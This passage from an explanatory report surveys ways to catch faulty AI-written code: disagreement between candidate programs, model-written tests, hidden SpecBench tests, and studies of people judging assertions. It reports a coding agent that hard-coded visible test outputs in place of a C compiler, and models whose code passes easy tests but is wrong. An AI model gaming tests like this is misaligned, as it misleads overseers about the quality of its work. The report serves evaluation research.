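In the human trial of APEL, 11 non-programmers labelled 240 requests with 75% accuracy, the same as the database experts who had originally labelled the data. The language model's first choice was right 59% of the time. The researchers had used APEL to establish the correct answers, which may have favoured it somewhat. In a simulation with a perfect annotator, the databases shown for each request contained about 10 records in total, compared with an average of more than 33,000 in the benchmark's own sample databases.

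The method can't reveal a mistake that all the candidates share. A faulty alternative can still expose a faulty program if the two fail on different inputs, but the method can find the right program only if it is among the candidates. Tiwari, Radhakrishna and colleagues (2020) showed in *Information-theoretic User Interaction* that choosing the most useful inputs to ask a person about is hard in general, and they used an approximate method instead. Some contest problems may also have no revealing input small enough to solve by hand.

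### Letting models write the tests

Language models can propose tests without a set of candidate programs. Yang, Kuang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Generate High-Quality Test Cases for Algorithm Problems?* with TestCase-Eval, a benchmark of 500 Codeforces problems from 2024 with 200 wrong submissions for each. In the first task, the model reads only the problem and writes a set of inputs meant to catch as many wrong programs as possible. In the second, the model also reads one wrong program and has one attempt to write an input that makes that program fail.

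| Task | Best model | Two human experts |
|---|---|---|
| One input, without seeing a program | 50.8% | 56.2% |
| Twenty inputs, without seeing a program | 95.7% | 97.2% |
| One input aimed at a given wrong program | 43.8% | 93.3% |

The experts attempted only 20 of the problems, so their figures are less certain. The large difference in the last row suggests that mid-2025 models were poor at finding faults by reading code but could compensate with many varied inputs. The best model was much worse at exposing slow programs (21.2%) than programs that gave wrong answers (52.2%).

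Models have since improved, and the agents that Xie and colleagues tested in 2026 found faults in hundreds of programs that AtCoder had accepted. But those agents had a correct solution to work from, and Yang and colleagues had correct submissions for every problem. An evaluator who has good test inputs but no reference solution still has to work out the expected output for each one. Asking a model for those outputs can introduce errors, and most of the machine-written repair tests that Rajan examined rejected the correct fix.

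The wrong submissions in TestCase-Eval also came from people. A model trained against easy tests may make a different mix of mistakes, fewer of which would be caught by a few varied inputs.

### Holding back tests of a different kind

Developers can find out how far a program has been fitted to its tests by keeping others out of sight. *SpecBench* does this for 30 large tasks, from a parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. A coding agent sees a specification and a set of tests that mostly check one feature each. Zhao and colleagues then run hidden tests that combine the same features, and calculate

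gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows. A hidden test might join two tables and group the result by a column that came from the join. The specification already requires such combinations, so a correct database passes both the visible and the hidden tests.

Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, whichever model they used, so these tests hardly distinguished good implementations from bad ones. The gap tended to be larger for bigger programs. Its 90th percentile, which only the worst tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. However, size accounted for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

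Most of the faulty programs had features that worked individually but failed when combined. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows could not find columns that the code for joining tables had added. Deliberate exploits were rare. In the most extreme case, an agent that was asked to write a C compiler instead stored the outputs of the visible test programs in a 2,900-line table, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run was a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search kept the table because it scored higher on the visible tests.

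To narrow the gap, Zhao and colleagues also showed the agent tests of combinations, leaving the hidden tests unchanged. The gap fell from 35 points to 9 on an SQL database task, but that task has only 11 hidden tests, so the improvement amounts to about three tests. The gap grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several other tasks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that richer tests help when an agent could already do the work but had no incentive to, and can widen the gap when the combinations are too hard for it.

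A large test suite can also leave out a whole kind of input. Claude's C Compiler, which a Claude model wrote under human supervision, passed a standard suite of more than 900 C programs. It passed 83.3% of the hidden *SpecBench* tests, and nearly all its failures involved invalid programs that a compiler should reject, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The standard suite contained only valid programs, so adding hundreds more of them would not have exposed the fault.

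Hidden tests therefore need to differ in kind from those used as the reward. Holding back a random selection of easy tests would catch a program that stores answers, but not one that works on every easy input and fails on the hard ones.

### Helping the evaluator read

Some researchers have proposed that people check short statements about a program instead of its full code. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether people can do this reliably. An assertion is a line of code stating a condition that must hold whenever the program works, for example that a returned list is in order. In an online survey, 86 Python programmers each saw up to ten short functions, each with an assertion written by a language model. They assumed each function was correct and judged whether the assertion described it correctly.

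Participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions and 49.0% of the incorrect ones. The odds of an accurate judgement (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 2.83 for correct assertions and 0.96 for incorrect ones. The first figure is nearly three times the second, and a statistical model that allowed for differences between participants and between functions gave a similar ratio of 2.94. Participants were about equally confident in both cases, at roughly 4 out of 5, and more experienced programmers did no better.

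The hardest example concerned a function that returns the items common to two lists, without duplicates. The incorrect assertion failed when an item appeared twice in the first list. Only 10% of participants noticed the error, while 92% accepted the correct assertion for the same function. People who consider only lists without repeats will miss the mistake, much as unit tests that cover only typical inputs miss errors in rare cases.

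The researchers expected plain-English explanations to help, but found no overall improvement, even when the explanation matched the assertion exactly. Explanations that left out one of the assertion's conditions made participants less accurate than exact ones did, and raised average confidence to 4.25 out of 5, compared with 3.99 with no explanation. Such explanations can make evaluators feel they understand the code without helping them find the error.

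Participants in the APEL trial had an easier job because they never had to decide whether to believe a description. They worked out the correct output for one small case, and a computer compared their answer with the programs' outputs. This may be why the method improved on the model's first choice even when participants could not program. But the two experiments differ in many other ways, so they do not establish that asking people for outputs is always better than explaining code to them.

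Breaking a long program into parts can also help people. *Learning Task Decomposition to Assist Humans in Competitive Programming* (2024) describes a method for learning how best to do this. The method rates each way of dividing a program by its "assistive value", meaning how feasible and quick it is for people to repair the divided program. Unlike the two-test rule, this rewards clarity directly. But repair differs from detection, because someone repairing a program already knows it is wrong.

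Wen and colleagues list task decomposition, generated tests, written critiques and debates between models as possible aids for evaluators. They point out that researchers have rarely tested these aids on subtle, misleading errors. An aid that helps people find ordinary bugs may help less with programs that have already passed easy tests.

### What each remedy requires

| Remedy | Reference solution | Evaluator's time | Tests kept out of training |
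|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Not for the program under review, but someone must supply labelled programs to train the probe | Almost none | Needed to label wrong programs that pass the rewarded tests |
| Disagreement between candidates | No, but the candidates must fail on different inputs | Enough to work out one small answer per question | No |
| Tests written by a model | Yes, unless a person works out the expected outputs | Little with a reference solution, a lot without one | No |
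| Hidden tests of a different kind | Useful for producing the expected outputs | None once the tests exist | Yes |
| Explanations | No | More reading, with no overall gain in the assertion study | No |
| Breaking a program into parts | No | Depends on how clear the parts are | No |

A person who wants to check one program usually has neither a reference solution nor a hidden set of tests. Looking for disagreement between candidate programs suits this case best, because extra candidates are easy to generate and the person has to supply only a few short answers. This method might have helped with the six misleading programs that Wen and colleagues print, since each fails on some very short input. In the cinema queue problem, for example, any candidate that correctly answered NO to the input 25 100 would have disagreed with the trained model's program.

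Developers who train a model are better placed to use hidden tests, but any test they hide cannot also be used for the reward. Wen and colleagues' control model improved when every original test counted towards its reward, but this left none for an independent check. With an average of 34 tests per problem, a developer could use 24 for the reward and reserve 10 that include kinds of input the others lack. The reserved tests become less useful if the developer repeatedly uses them to choose between versions of the model, because that choice also favours programs that happen to pass them.
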